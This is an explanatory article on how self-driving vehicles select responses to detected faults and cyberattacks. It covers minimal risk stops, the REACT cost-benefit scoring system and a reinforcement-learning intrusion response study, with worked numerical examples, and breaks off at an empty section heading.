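# How self-driving vehicles choose a response to faults and attacks, and how safe it is to learn that choice

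## What happens after a self-driving vehicle detects a fault or an attack

A self-driving vehicle has an automated driving system, a combination of sensors, computers and software that steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. The system can break down, and outsiders can attack it because its parts communicate over networks. An anomaly is a departure from normal behaviour in the vehicle's sensors, software, network or surroundings. A detector watches for anomalies and raises an alarm; a detector built for attacks is called an intrusion detection system. The vehicle then follows its response policy, a rule that determines the response from the alarm and the vehicle's situation. Responses range from writing a line in a log file to bringing the vehicle to a full stop. Engineers can write the policy by hand or have software learn it by trial and error, a method called reinforcement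 learning. Learned response policies exist as research systems, but no robotaxi operator is known to use one on public roads.

### From alarm to diagnosis

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), that run functions such as the engine, the brakes and the infotainment system. They exchange messages over internal networks such as the Controller Area Network (CAN bus), a shared line on which messages by default carry no proof of who sent them. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) describes how an intruder can exploit these connections in a stepping-stone attack, taking over a weakly protected unit, such as the infotainment system, and working from there towards a critical one, such as engine control.

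A self-driving car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway when its detector raises an alarm because the speed reported for one wheel no longer agrees with the other three. The sensor on that wheel may have failed, which would be a fault, or someone may be sending false wheel-speed messages over the CAN bus, which would be an attack. The wheel may also be slipping on ice, in which case the sensor and the network are working correctly. Cutting off the control unit that sends the reading is a sensible response to an attack, but if the wheel is slipping, it deprives the braking system of a correct measurement when it needs one.

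Real causes are at least as varied. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) compiled nearly 30 reasons why an automated vehicle might have to end a trip early. Their group of driving failures includes hardware faults, software errors, flash ice, fog banks and objects on the road. One entry in that group, on failures of the traffic management system, mentions malicious cyberattacks. They list separately cases where the vehicle reaches the limits of its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for) and events that its designers never considered.

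Measurements often don't show whether a fault or an attack caused a problem. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (Roy and Dey, 2023) analyzes this problem mathematically for a general computer-controlled machine. Suppose a model of the machine reveals an unexplained disturbance, η. If an attacker has tampered with the commands, η = Bα, where the matrix B describes how commands affect the machine and α is what the attacker added. If a part has failed, η = Ef, where E describes how faults affect the machine and f is the size of the fault. The test classifies the disturbance as an attack or a fault by checking which could produce a value closer to the estimated η. An attacker can defeat the test if some α makes Bα equal to Ef, because the attack then produces the same disturbance as a fault.

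The test worked in simulation, but it took about 0.2 seconds to label a simulated fault correctly. Roy and Dey assumed that faults and attacks never occur together and that the attacker does not tamper with the sensors. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold on the road.

Extra evidence helps distinguish faults from attacks. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues from work on energy systems that physical measurements alone do not separate the two accurately, and adds software logs to the analysis. For vehicles, *Anomaly Detection from Cyber Threats via Infrastructure to Automated Vehicle* (2021) examined false data sent by roadside equipment at intersections. It found that most of the dangerous anomalies could be detected, especially when the vehicle had redundant sensors of its own for comparison.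 In the motorway example, a camera-based estimate of the car's motion could provide that comparison. But the car travels about 30 metres every second while the comparison runs, so the policy may have to act before the diagnosis is finished.

### Passive and active responses

A passive response records the fault or attack, reports it or warns about it, without changing the vehicle or its network. An active response changes the network, the software or the vehicle's motion. *Smart Vehicle Cybersecurity* (Bondalapati, Narkedamilli and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, with logging an intrusion as an example of a passive response and rebooting software and rerouting data as examples of active ones. It also classes adjusting the detector's settings as passive, but this is a borderline case because a less sensitive detector will miss some later attacks.

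For the wheel-speed alarm the options might look like this:

| Response | Kind | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Log additional network data | Passive | Preserves evidence; the car drives on as before |
| Notify the manufacturer's security centre | Passive | Human analysts learn of the alarm, possibly much later |
| Use an estimate from other sensors | Active | Braking relies on a substitute value |
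| Restart the control unit | Active | Its functions disappear for a moment |
| Isolate the control unit | Active | Its messages, true or false, no longer reach other units |
| Slow down, pull over or stop | Active | The car's motion changes, and other traffic has to react |

Hamad and colleagues collected 33 generic responses of this sort, from extra logging to isolation and a restricted "safe mode", and grouped most of them by what the attack has done to the vehicle. Passive responses take few resources but do not stop an attack in progress. Outside help can also be slow. Hamad and colleagues cite a warning from the European Union's cybersecurity agency that responding to highly critical attacks could take days or even weeks, and this delay is their main argument for having the vehicle choose its own response.

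### Stopping is an active response

Stopping looks like the natural default when nothing else seems certain, and the standard terms encourage that view. The engineering body SAE defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). The manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to that condition is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. Newer texts have begun to change these terms. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a 2026 amendment to a draft UN regulation that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

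"Minimal" here means the lowest risk available, which may still be high. Brettin, Salem and colleagues therefore distinguish the minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. The British standards body, BSI, weakened its own definition within a few months. Its *Minimal risk condition* (2020) at first described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but the June 2020 version describes a stopped condition reached "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), a vehicle stopped on a wide shoulder with its flashers on has reached a minimal risk condition as people generally use the term, but it is an open question whether a halt in an active travel lane qualifies.

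How a vehicle should stop depends on the fault and where the vehicle is. In examples from Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) might stop immediately.

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of a rear-end collision when a remotely driven car loses its radio link and brakes to a standstill. The researchers took about 186,000 scenes of one vehicle following another from drone recordings of a straight urban road, and simulated the front vehicle braking without warning at 3.41 m/s². If the driver behind reacted after one second, 8 to 9% of the scenes ended in a rear-end collision, depending on the model of the driver. If the driver reacted after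 two seconds, 49 to 73% did. Halving the front vehicle's deceleration reduced the two-second range to 19 to 35%, but braking more gently also lengthens the stopping distance, so the vehicle may reach an obstacle ahead before it stops.

These percentages are shares of simulated scenes, many taken from consecutive frames of the same recording, and Brettin and colleagues warn against reading them as crash rates. The mechanism should still apply to self-driving cars, because a driver behind one cannot see a network alarm, just as they cannot see a lost radio link.

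Stopping can cause harm even without a collision. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such cases. During severe weather in Austin, Texas, in 2024, several driverless vehicles pulled over, as their safety response required, and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a driverless vehicle in the same city reportedly stopped in the roadway near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew.

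### Execution and recovery

A vehicle may be unable to carry out the response it selects, for example if it has no backup sensor to switch to. REACT, a prototype response system that Hamad and colleagues tested on a small embedded computer, checks for this after making a selection. The software assesses the intrusion, lists the possible responses, selects one and then checks whether it is feasible. If it isn't, the software removes that response from the list and selects another. "No action" is always feasible and remains as the last candidate, so the search always ends. Once the affected control units have carried out the response, the software waits for a set time and has the detector check again. If the attack persists or has moved to another unit, the sequence restarts.

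Recovery from a stop is harder, and Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards leave most of it open. In their account, the vehicle alerts a remote operator, who first establishes whether the cause of the stop has gone. If a health check confirms that it has, the vehicle can return to traffic. Otherwise it can stay put until someone removes it, or drive with reduced capability to a shoulder, an exit or a parking area. Moving a car from a motorway lane to the shoulder has risks, even though it seems better than waiting. The radio link might fail halfway, the damaged car might swerve into the next lane, and drivers who have got used to a stationary obstacle might not expect it to move. An operator may therefore have to choose between two unacceptable risks. Kröger and Brettin suggest that if a stop would lead to such a choice, designers should ask whether the vehicle ought to be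 driving there at all.

### When an active response is worth its cost

The choice between responses can be put as a small calculation. Let p be the probability that the alarm is genuine, L the harm if a genuine alarm goes unanswered, and c the cost of an active response, which the vehicle pays whether the alarm is genuine or not. Assume that the response fully averts the harm. Doing nothing then costs pL on average and responding costs c, so the vehicle should respond actively when

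pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

In an invented example, L is 1,000 units of harm and c is 10 for isolating the control unit. The threshold is then 10/1,000, or 1%, so even an alarm that is probably false can justify isolation. If the response is instead to stop in a motorway lane, c rises to 300 and the threshold to 30%. An alarm with a 20% chance of being genuine therefore justifies isolating the unit but not stopping. In general, the threshold rises with c, so a more dangerous response requires stronger evidence.

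REACT selects responses by linear programming, an optimisation method, and applies a simpler version of this test. The cost of the response must be less than the impact of the attack, or c < L. Hamad and colleagues assume the detector is right, which means setting p to 1. With real detectors, p can be low, particularly when attacks are rare.

Few responses prevent all the harm, and a policy usually has more than two to choose from. Suppose isolation prevents only 60% of the harm while the stop prevents all of it. The expected loss is now 10 + 400p for isolation, 300 for the stop and 1,000p for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best while p is below about 1.7%, isolation is best from there to 72.5%, and the stop is best above that. A policy that chooses the stop as soon as p passes 30% would overlook isolation, which has a much lower expected loss at that point.

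### Written rules and learned policies

A hand-written policy can be a table. One row might be "if the alarm concerns wheel speed, the car is on a motorway and other sensors can supply the value, isolate the unit and slow down". Engineers can read every row before the car leaves the factory and trace any decision back to its row. However, alarms, speeds, lanes, weather and traffic combine into far more situations than anyone will write rows for.

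In reinforcement learning, software learns the mapping through practice. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) explain how this applies to driving in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. The software that learns is called the agent. The state describes the situation, such as the positions of cars and the colour of a traffic light. When the agent takes an action, such as braking, it reaches a new state and receives a reward, a number that might be positive for progress towards the destination and negative for a collision. The agent's policy is its strategy for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

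In the motorway example, the actions would be to log, isolate, slow down or stop, and the designers might set the rewards at −10 for isolating, −300 for stopping in the lane and −1,000 for the harm from an unanswered attack. After many simulated alarms, the agent should learn to respond roughly in line with the calculation above, without being given p or the threshold. Demontis and colleagues also distinguish the true state from the observation, which is the possibly incomplete information the agent receives. The state includes whether an alarm is genuine, but the agent observes only the alarm.

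The designers' choice of discount factor also affects what the agent learns, though less visibly. Agents usually maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the alarm is certainly genuine and the harm will arrive four steps from now. With γ at 0.9, the loss of 1,000 counts as 656, so stopping, with its loss of 300, is the better choice. With γ at 0.5, the same loss counts as 62.5, and an agent choosing between stopping and doing nothing would learn to do nothing. This mistake is harder to see than it would be in a rule table, where a row would state the wrong response explicitly, because it follows from a single training parameter.

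Whether written or learned, the policy needs information about how reliable the alarm is, what consequences each response would have in the current situation, and what the traffic rules allow. The alarm's reliability determines p, and the detector alone may be unable to supply it. The consequences depend on the surroundings, since stopping in front of a lorry is more dangerous than stopping on an empty shoulder. The response with the least serious consequences may involve crossing a solid line to reach the shoulder. Continuing to drive can also break the rules. In some of the event sequences that Kröger and Brettin worked through, the vehicle drove on in conflict with the traffic rules or its own design.

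## REACT: choosing a response by scored costs and benefits

REACT is a response policy that uses scores instead of a table of rules. Security experts rate in advance how much each response would disrupt the vehicle and how much it would help. When the detector reports an attack, the software estimates how serious the attack is and uses the scores to select a response. Hamad and colleagues designed REACT only for attacks, not for problems such as a worn sensor or an icy road. It is not trained, but it adjusts some of the scores after each response.

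### Why the vehicle decides for itself

A manufacturer can leave the choice of response to a vehicle security operation centre (VSOC), where analysts monitor data from a whole fleet and decide how to deal with attacks. Hamad and colleagues see several problems with relying on one. Each car accumulates terabytes of data, and in a city hundreds of cars may try to send theirs from the same area. Attackers can also target the connection. While a car waits for the centre to respond, it must either keep driving with a compromised component or switch off one it may need.

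The length of that wait is less certain than their account suggests. The estimate of days or even weeks comes from *Good Practices for Security of Smart Cars* (2019), a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. It refers to the time needed to patch a phone app that gives access to a car, in a scenario where someone has hacked the app. For another attack, in which stickers make cars misread a traffic sign, ENISA expects repairs within hours of discovery. Patching software takes longer than telling a car to isolate a control unit, so the estimate doesn't show that a centre would need days to make a first response.

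Human analysis takes time, however. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025) describes playbooks that guide a centre's staff through each alert and can include manual analysis. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) reports on a prototype that could respond either inside the vehicle or through a cloud service. The response inside the vehicle could only block malicious traffic. The cloud response, which moved the affected software elsewhere, could restore communication but took significantly longer, and manual analysis could add to the delay. This suggests a division of labour in which the car contains the attack and the centre repairs the damage. REACT allows for this, since its responses include notifying the centre and requesting a software update.

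### From written rules to a catalogue

Some of the same researchers had earlier built a system with written rules. *Red-Zone* (Hamad, Tsantekidis and Prevelakis, 2019) describes a period of observation between normal behaviour and shutdown. For example, a program that exceeds its usual running time enters the "red zone", where it keeps running under observation while the vehicle restricts its communication and warns other units. If the program passes a second limit, the system kills it. The researchers were wary of immediately killing and restarting a component, because this could cause an accident and the attacker might break into the new copy through the same flaw.

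*Red-Zone* illustrates the approach with an attack on a car's satellite positioning. The rules could switch the car to inertial navigation or start a clean copy of the positioning software on another control unit. The map display would keep running, with a warning that its data might be wrong. Each rule combined conditions such as the program's behaviour, the severity of the attack and the vehicle's operating mode. A Raspberry Pi 3, a small single-board computer, evaluated the rules in milliseconds. Writing them was harder, and *Red-Zone* says that expressing all the relevant circumstances in static rules or a decision table "is not a trivial task".

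For REACT, Hamad and colleagues reduced the number of cases by classifying attacks by what they do to the vehicle. A list of known attacks would be long, and it would not cover new ones. They use five outcomes instead:

| Attack outcome | Example of a cause | Some of the responses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered information | Manipulated input makes a camera misclassify an object | Use redundant information; create a backup |
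| Altered timing | An attack on a network or on time-critical software | Correct the timing; redirect traffic |
| Disclosed information | Eavesdropping on messages | Change the firewall; isolate the network |
| Unavailable system | A flood of requests blocks a component | Limit the attacker's resources; enter safe mode |
| Altered behaviour | Tampering with a component's data or settings | Correct the behaviour; restart the component |

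The catalogue links 19 of its 33 responses to particular outcomes, many of them to more than one. Almost all of these 19 are active. The other 14 suit any attack. They include most of the passive responses, such as tracing communication, adding logging, running a security audit and notifying the operation centre, as well as drastic active ones, such as killing a process, blocking traffic and isolating a component. Lowering a source's trust level falls between active and passive, because the source's messages stay on the network but other components become more cautious about using them.

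The catalogue mainly covers the vehicle's computers and networks. Slowing down, pulling over and stopping are not among its 33 entries, although "safe mode" could involve any of them.

REACT also falls between automated and autonomous incident response, as Hamad and Steinhorst define them in *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (2023). An automated system triggers a pre-programmed response each time it detects an attack, while an autonomous system generates and chooses its own response. REACT decides while the car is running, but it can only choose from a list that people wrote beforehand. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises most work in the field for this reliance on limited, pre-defined actions.

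### Scoring the attack and the responses

The attack score comes from HEAVENS, a method that engineers use to assess risks while designing a vehicle. HEAVENS adds up four kinds of impact: safety (S), financial (F), operational (O) and privacy (P). Its safety and financial scores run up to 1,000 and the other two only up to 100. Hamad and colleagues put all four on the same scale of 0, 1, 10 or 100, for no, low, medium or high impact. They also added a fifth term, E, for the environment, and gave each term a weight w:

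I = w_S·S + w_F·F + w_O·O + w_P·P + w_E·E

E could reflect road conditions or nearby objects, but the prototype uses only speed. E is 0 below 30 km/h, 1 from 30 km/h, 10 from 50 km/h and 100 from 75 km/h upwards.

The cost of a response depends on how much it reduces the availability (A) and the performance (Perf) of the vehicle's systems, again on a scale from 0 to 100:

c = w_A·A + w_Perf·Perf

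The benefit has the same form as the attack impact, without the environment:

b = w_S·S + w_F·F + w_O·O + w_P·P

In this formula, S is the safety benefit of the response, and the other letters change meaning in the same way.

The scale rises by factors of ten, so a wrong rating can change a score tenfold. Because all the categories share this scale, a severe privacy breach counts as much as a severe danger to life unless the weights correct for it. Hamad and colleagues wanted safety and operation to matter more than money and privacy, but their prototype used only weights of one or zero. Security experts supply the initial ratings, and Hamad and colleagues acknowledge that a poor rating can lead to an undesired response.

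### Three ways to select a response

Simple additive weighting gives each response a score. It divides the response's benefit by the highest benefit among the candidate responses, divides the lowest cost among them by the response's cost, and takes a weighted average of the two results. The method selects the response with the highest score.

This method compares responses only with each other, so it may choose a drastic response to a trivial attack. Hamad and colleagues tried to prevent this by capping each response's combined score according to the attack's impact. But the cap does not limit the cost itself, and in one of their tests the adapted method still selected responses that cost more than the attack.

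The other two methods use linear programming. Each response i has a variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the vehicle carries it out and 0 if it does not. The maximum-benefit method looks for the largest Σsᵢbᵢ, while the minimum-cost method looks for the smallest Σsᵢcᵢ. Both have to satisfy two constraints:

Σsᵢcᵢ < I  and  Σsᵢ = 1

The cost of the response must be below the impact of the attack, and the vehicle must carry out exactly one response. Because only one is allowed, the software could simply cross out every response whose cost is too high and take the one with the highest benefit, or the lowest cost, from those left. The one-response limit also prevents REACT from combining responses that don't conflict, such as isolating a unit and notifying the operation centre in the same step.

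Hamad and colleagues gave "no action" a cost similar to the impact of the attack and a benefit of zero, so that the minimum-cost method would not choose it every time.

### One attack, three candidates

Suppose an intruder has taken over the control unit that reports wheel speed, and the car is travelling at 110 km/h. Experts have rated the attack 100 for safety, 10 for financial impact, 10 for operation and 0 for privacy. At this speed E adds another 100. With all weights at one, the impact is 220. The software has three candidates, with invented scores:

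| Response | Cost (A + Perf) | Benefit (S + F + O + P) |
|---|---|---|
| Log more network data | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Use an estimate from other sensors | 1 + 10 = 11 | 100 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 110 |
| Restart the control unit | 100 + 10 = 110 | 100 + 10 + 10 + 0 = 120 |

All three costs are below 220, so every candidate is allowed. Maximizing benefit selects the restart, which has a benefit of 120. Minimizing cost selects logging, which leaves the attack running. Neither selects the estimate from other sensors, which has almost the same benefit as the restart at a tenth of the cost. Subtracting cost from benefit would select it, since it scores 99, compared with 10 for the restart and 0 for logging.

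Additive weighting does no better here. With equal weights for cost and benefit, logging and the estimate each get a mark of 0.504, and the restart gets 0.505. Slightly more weight on cost makes logging win, and no choice of weights makes the estimate win. This is because the method marks a response's cost by dividing the lowest cost by that response's cost. Logging costs only 1 and the estimate costs 11, so the estimate's mark for cost is only 1/11.

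### What the tests measured

Hamad and colleagues tested REACT in two scenarios. In the first, a car is travelling at 70 km/h in a rural area when manipulated input to its front camera changes how its acceleration control behaves. In the second, the car is stationary and an attacker obtains information from the infotainment system, as in the first step of a real attack on a vehicle. The software ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, whose 1.5 GHz processor the researchers consider close to the high-performance chips in cars.

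Listing the possible responses took about 4 milliseconds. Selecting one took about 30 milliseconds on average with the slowest method, and maximum benefit typically took the longest. A car at 110 km/h travels just under a metre in 30 milliseconds. Linear programming used about 19 megabytes of memory and additive weighting about 11. The timings exclude detecting the attack and carrying out the response. The researchers had not yet built the software to carry out responses on the individual control units.

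In one test, REACT treated every selected response as infeasible and kept proposing the next one, which showed how each method ranked the responses. The maximum-benefit method started with the most beneficial responses, and the minimum-cost method started with the lowest-cost ones. When a response fails, REACT lowers each of that response's benefit ratings by one step, from 100 to 10 or from 10 to 1. When a response succeeds, REACT restores any lowered ratings and multiplies the weights by random factors, between 0.8 and 1.2 in the tests, so that attackers cannot predict the next response.

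In runs where the researchers declared every response a failure, the maximum-benefit method switched to other responses. The minimum-cost method kept selecting the same one because its calculation leaves out benefit. In a car, it could keep repeating a response that does not work.

This is a good reason to reject minimum cost for the first response to an attack. Hamad and colleagues keep it for follow-up steps such as alerting the operation centre, and they reject additive weighting because it can exceed the impact of the attack. They prefer maximum benefit because it starts with the responses that should help most. But the benefit figures are experts' ratings, and the researchers themselves judged whether each response had succeeded. The tests show that REACT can rank responses quickly on modest hardware, but not that its first choice would stop an attack or keep the car safe.

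The random factors can also change the selection. In the wheel-speed example, a factor of 0.8 on all the weights for the restart would reduce its benefit from 120 to 96. At the next identical attack, REACT would instead select the estimate from other sensors, which has a benefit of 110. This randomness makes the system harder for attackers to predict and for engineers to test. It had no effect in the camera scenario, because safe mode scored so far above the alternatives that REACT chose it every time when selecting by maximum benefit.

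### If the detector is wrong

REACT treats every alarm as genuine and relies on the detector to identify the attack's source, target and type. If the detector misclassifies altered timing as altered behaviour, REACT starts from the wrong list of responses. Hamad and colleagues point to newer detectors that can supply these details, for example by recognising the electronic "fingerprint" of a control unit, but they did not connect one to REACT.

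A false alarm can also distort the scores. Suppose the wheel is slipping on ice and the detector reports an attack. REACT restarts the control unit, but the wheel keeps slipping and the alarm continues. REACT therefore counts the restart as a failure and lowers its benefit from 120 to 12. It then tries another response, which won't stop the alarm either. If a real attack follows, the restart will still have the reduced benefit, because only a successful use restores it.

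Weighting the impact by p, the probability that the alarm is genuine, would partly solve this problem. In the example, the restart has a cost of 110 and the impact is 220, so p would have to be above 50% for the weighted impact to exceed the cost.

### Speed counts in only one formula

Restarting a control unit is usually harmless in a parked car but may be dangerous on a motorway. REACT assigns the restart the same cost in both places because the environment appears only in the formula for the attack's impact. In the camera scenario, for example, the responses REACT proposed for a car travelling at 70 km/h included restarting its acceleration control, with no extra cost for the speed.

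Speed affects the selection in the opposite way to what safety requires, because a higher speed raises the impact I and lets responses with higher costs meet the condition c < I. For example, a milder attack on the wheel-speed unit, rated 10 for safety and 10 for operation, has an impact of 20 in a parked car. The restart has a cost of 110, so it fails the condition, and maximum benefit selects the estimate from other sensors. At 110 km/h on a motorway, the impact rises to 120, so the restart meets the condition and maximum benefit selects it.

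Hamad and colleagues tested the influence of speed. As speed increased from 0 to 100 km/h, the calculated impact rose from 200 to 300 in the camera scenario and from 120 to 220 in the infotainment scenario, but each method selected the same response at 0, 50 and 100 km/h. The researchers explain that both attacks already had a high impact without the speed term, and they expect speed to matter more in milder attacks. In those attacks, however, speed can cause the reversal just described, and giving the environment more weight, as they suggest, would make it more likely.

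The preconditions REACT checks before carrying out a response could fix part of this. Because the software receives information about the vehicle's state, engineers could permit a restart only when the car is stationary. But the example Hamad and colleagues give concerns only feasibility, and their ranking tests did not evaluate real preconditions. A precondition can forbid a restart above a certain speed, but it cannot make the restart gradually less attractive as traffic gets faster or denser. Engineers would also have to write preconditions for every risky response, which brings back much of the work the scores were meant to save.

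Adding speed to the cost would not change the choice in the original example. If the motorway added 100 to the restart's cost, the total would be 210, still below the impact of 220, so maximum benefit would still select the restart. The objective would also have to change, for instance to benefit minus cost. The restart would then score −90 and the estimate from other sensors 99.

Hamad and colleagues considered cost models that use live data throughout, but chose a simpler one as a compromise between plausible results and vehicles' limited computing power. Doing a few more sums would take very little computing power, but it would be harder to rate how dangerous each response is at different speeds and in different traffic.

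### Why the researchers rejected learned selection

Hamad and colleagues also considered methods that learn from data, including Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. They accepted that such methods can handle large amounts of data and select a response quickly, but rejected them without running a comparison. Some need a lot of memory and computing power, some can produce unrealistic responses, and most need training data. Their outputs are also uncertain, and a learned policy may choose badly if the vehicle meets conditions very different from those in the data.

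The uncertainty of the outputs is probably the strongest of these objections. An engineer can recalculate any choice REACT makes from a short list of scores if the software has recorded the random factors. The engineer can also see the reversal on the motorway in the formulas without a test drive, whereas a similar flaw in a trained network would be harder to find.

The objections about data and unfamiliar conditions apply to REACT too. Its ratings come from expert judgement, and its only information about the car's surroundings is the speed. The researchers say that testing the complete system would need real-world data from both normal driving and attacks. The objection about computing power could be tested by measurement, but they did not measure a trained alternative on the same hardware. Other researchers have trained agents to respond to attacks on a vehicle's internal network. Because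 REACT is modular, such an agent could replace linear programming, and engineers could keep the cost limit and the preconditions as checks on its choices.

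## A trained agent for attacks on the vehicle's internal network

In 2024, Hamad and colleagues rejected reinforcement learning for REACT without testing it. That same year, Yoon, Soon and colleagues trained agents to choose a vehicle's response to three kinds of attack on the CAN bus (*Intrusion Response System for In-Vehicle Networks*). Flooding sends so many messages that the anti-lock brake controller doesn't receive the ones it needs in time. Spoofing inserts false messages about engine speed or the selected gear. Fuzzing sends random, meaningless data that can bring the vehicle to a halt. The vehicle has to reach its destination before a deadline while the attacks continue.

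### Six defences and a short menu for each attack

The agent has six options, counting the option of doing nothing:

| Defence | What it does | Cost | Offered against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limiting | Caps the number of messages a control unit sends or receives | 1 | Flooding |
| Software update | Patches the control unit's software | 1 | Random messages |
| Access control list | Denies the attacking device access to the network | 2 | Flooding, spoofing |
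| Network filtering | Restricts traffic from suspicious sources | 3 | Flooding, spoofing |
| Input validation | Handles malformed messages before they do damage | 3 | Random messages |
| No defence | Leaves the network as it is | None given | All three |

The costs stand for low, medium and high. Yoon and colleagues assigned them according to each defence's presumed complexity and resource use, without considering its effect on a moving car. For example, a software update has the lowest cost, although it has to arrive through the vehicle's wireless unit, which is one of the attacker's entry points.

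The last column of the table lists the options the agent can choose from once the detector has identified an attack. There are four for flooding and three for each of the other attacks. When the detector reports no attack, the agent can choose from all six. This restriction keeps the agent from wasting training on unsuitable defences, such as software updates against flooding. As in REACT, if the detector misidentifies the attack, the agent is given the wrong options.

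### The reward for a single response

After each response, the agent receives a reward with two parts:

R = α(Nₜ − Nₜ₊₁) + β/(1 + c)

Nₜ is the number of attacks that have succeeded up to step t, and c is the cost of the response. The first part is −α if the latest attack succeeds, because the count rises by one, and zero if it fails. The second part shrinks as c increases. The weights α and β add up to 1.

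Suppose both weights are 0.5, doing nothing costs nothing, and an attack always succeeds if the vehicle does nothing. The reward for doing nothing is then −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A defence with a cost of 1 that works with probability q earns, on average,

−0.5(1 − q) + 0.5/2 = 0.5q − 0.25.

This is above zero only if q is above 0.5, so the defence has to work more than half the time to be worth using. For any cost and any weights, the condition is q > (β/α) × c/(1 + c). Yoon and colleagues used weights of 0.67 for attacks and 0.33 for cost, which makes the agent much readier to act:

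| Cost of the defence | Success rate needed with equal weights | Success rate needed with 0.67 and 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 37% |

The formula also treats high-cost defences as similar in cost. Against spoofing, the agent can choose an access control list at a cost of 2 or network filtering at a cost of 3. With the researchers' weights, filtering scores higher once its success rate is about 4 percentage points above the list's.

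The reward doesn't account for collisions or late arrival. The researchers' stated aim includes finishing the trip before the deadline, but the agent learns about the trip only indirectly, through successful attacks. If a defence itself disrupted the driving, the agent would receive the same fixed penalty as for using that defence in a parked car.

### What the entropy term does

Before it chooses, the agent assigns each response a probability. Entropy measures how evenly it spreads them:

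H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of response a in state s. If the agent gives each of the four responses to flooding a 25% chance, the entropy H is 1.39. If it gives one response 97% and the others 1% each, H falls to 0.17. Entropy regularisation adds H, multiplied by a coefficient, to the quantity that training maximises. The agent therefore keeps trying alternatives for longer instead of settling on the first response that works.

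The entropy term can leave some randomness in the finished policy. In a hypothetical case with two responses, one earns 0.1 more reward than the other and the entropy coefficient is also 0.1. The best trade-off between reward and entropy is then to choose the better response 73% of the time. Engineers could remove this randomness after training by always taking the most probable response.

Yoon and colleagues call their method "uncertainty-aware" because its entropy term measures how uncertain the agent is about which response to choose. The term does not measure uncertainty about whether the alarm is correct. The detector passes on only the type of attack, so the agent cannot distinguish a low-confidence alarm from a high-confidence one.

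### The simulation and its results

The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Yoon and colleagues trained it on network traffic that other researchers had recorded from a real car during message-injection attacks, and it was nearly 97% accurate. They simulated the trips, the attacks and the effects of the defences. Each defence worked with a set probability, whose value the paper does not give.

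The researchers compared six schemes while varying how often the attacker struck. Two used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts the agent's probabilities in small steps, one with the menus and one with all six options. Two used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-term reward of each response, again one with the menus and one without. The fifth chose a defence at random, and the sixth never defended.

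Compared with random defence and no defence, the trained agents reduced the share of attacks that succeeded by up to 60% and improved the share of trips completed on time by up to 70%. The abstract also claims an advantage over "state-of-the-art" methods, but the comparison included no rival response system such as REACT.

Random defence is easy to beat because it picks from all six options regardless of the attack. It chooses an active defence from the flooding menu only half the time when the attack is flooding, and it chooses from the right menu only a third of the time for spoofing or random messages. Comparing the agents with a random choice from the correct menu would have better tested what they had learned.

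Agents that chose from menus did better than agents that chose from the full list of responses. The full list contains everything on each menu, so an agent that had finished learning should do at least as well with the full list. Training evidently had not found the best policy, even though the agent had only four possible inputs and six responses. The best agents therefore owed part of their performance to knowledge that people had written into the menus beforehand.

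The menus shortened PPO training from 1,197 to 778 seconds on a laptop-class processor. DQN training took more than six hours with or without them, and they shortened it by only about 2%.

### The whole policy fits in a short table

The agent's state contains only the type of attack detected. It leaves out driving speed, traffic, earlier responses and the importance of the affected control unit. A fixed policy can therefore assign only one response to each of four cases. For example, it might use rate limiting for flooding, an access control list for spoofing, a software update for random messages and no defence when there is no attack.

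The menus allow only 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 ways to fill in the three attack rows. Yoon and colleagues could have run all 36 tables through the simulation and kept the best. They did not test a hand-written table, so their results cannot show that training did better than a table an engineer could write in a few minutes.

Learning is useful when nobody knows the defences' success rates, because an agent can discover by trial which one works best. But in this simulation the designers had to supply those rates, and anyone who has them can fill in the table using the reward formula, without training an agent. Suppose rate limiting stops 70% of floods and filtering stops 80%. The average reward is the sum of a term for the floods that succeed and a term for the cost of the defence. With the researchers' weights, this is −0.201 + 0.165 = −0.036 for rate limiting and −0.134 + 0.083 = −0.051 for filtering,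 so rate limiting goes in the table.

 

Learning becomes more useful when success depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance, or when one response changes which attacks come next. The agent would have to observe those circumstances. If rate limiting worked 90% of the time in town and 30% on a motorway, an agent that observes only the attack type, "flooding", would learn a single response for both. Yoon and colleagues plan to study weaker detectors, human input and combined defences against simultaneous attacks.

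### Adding memory and driving context

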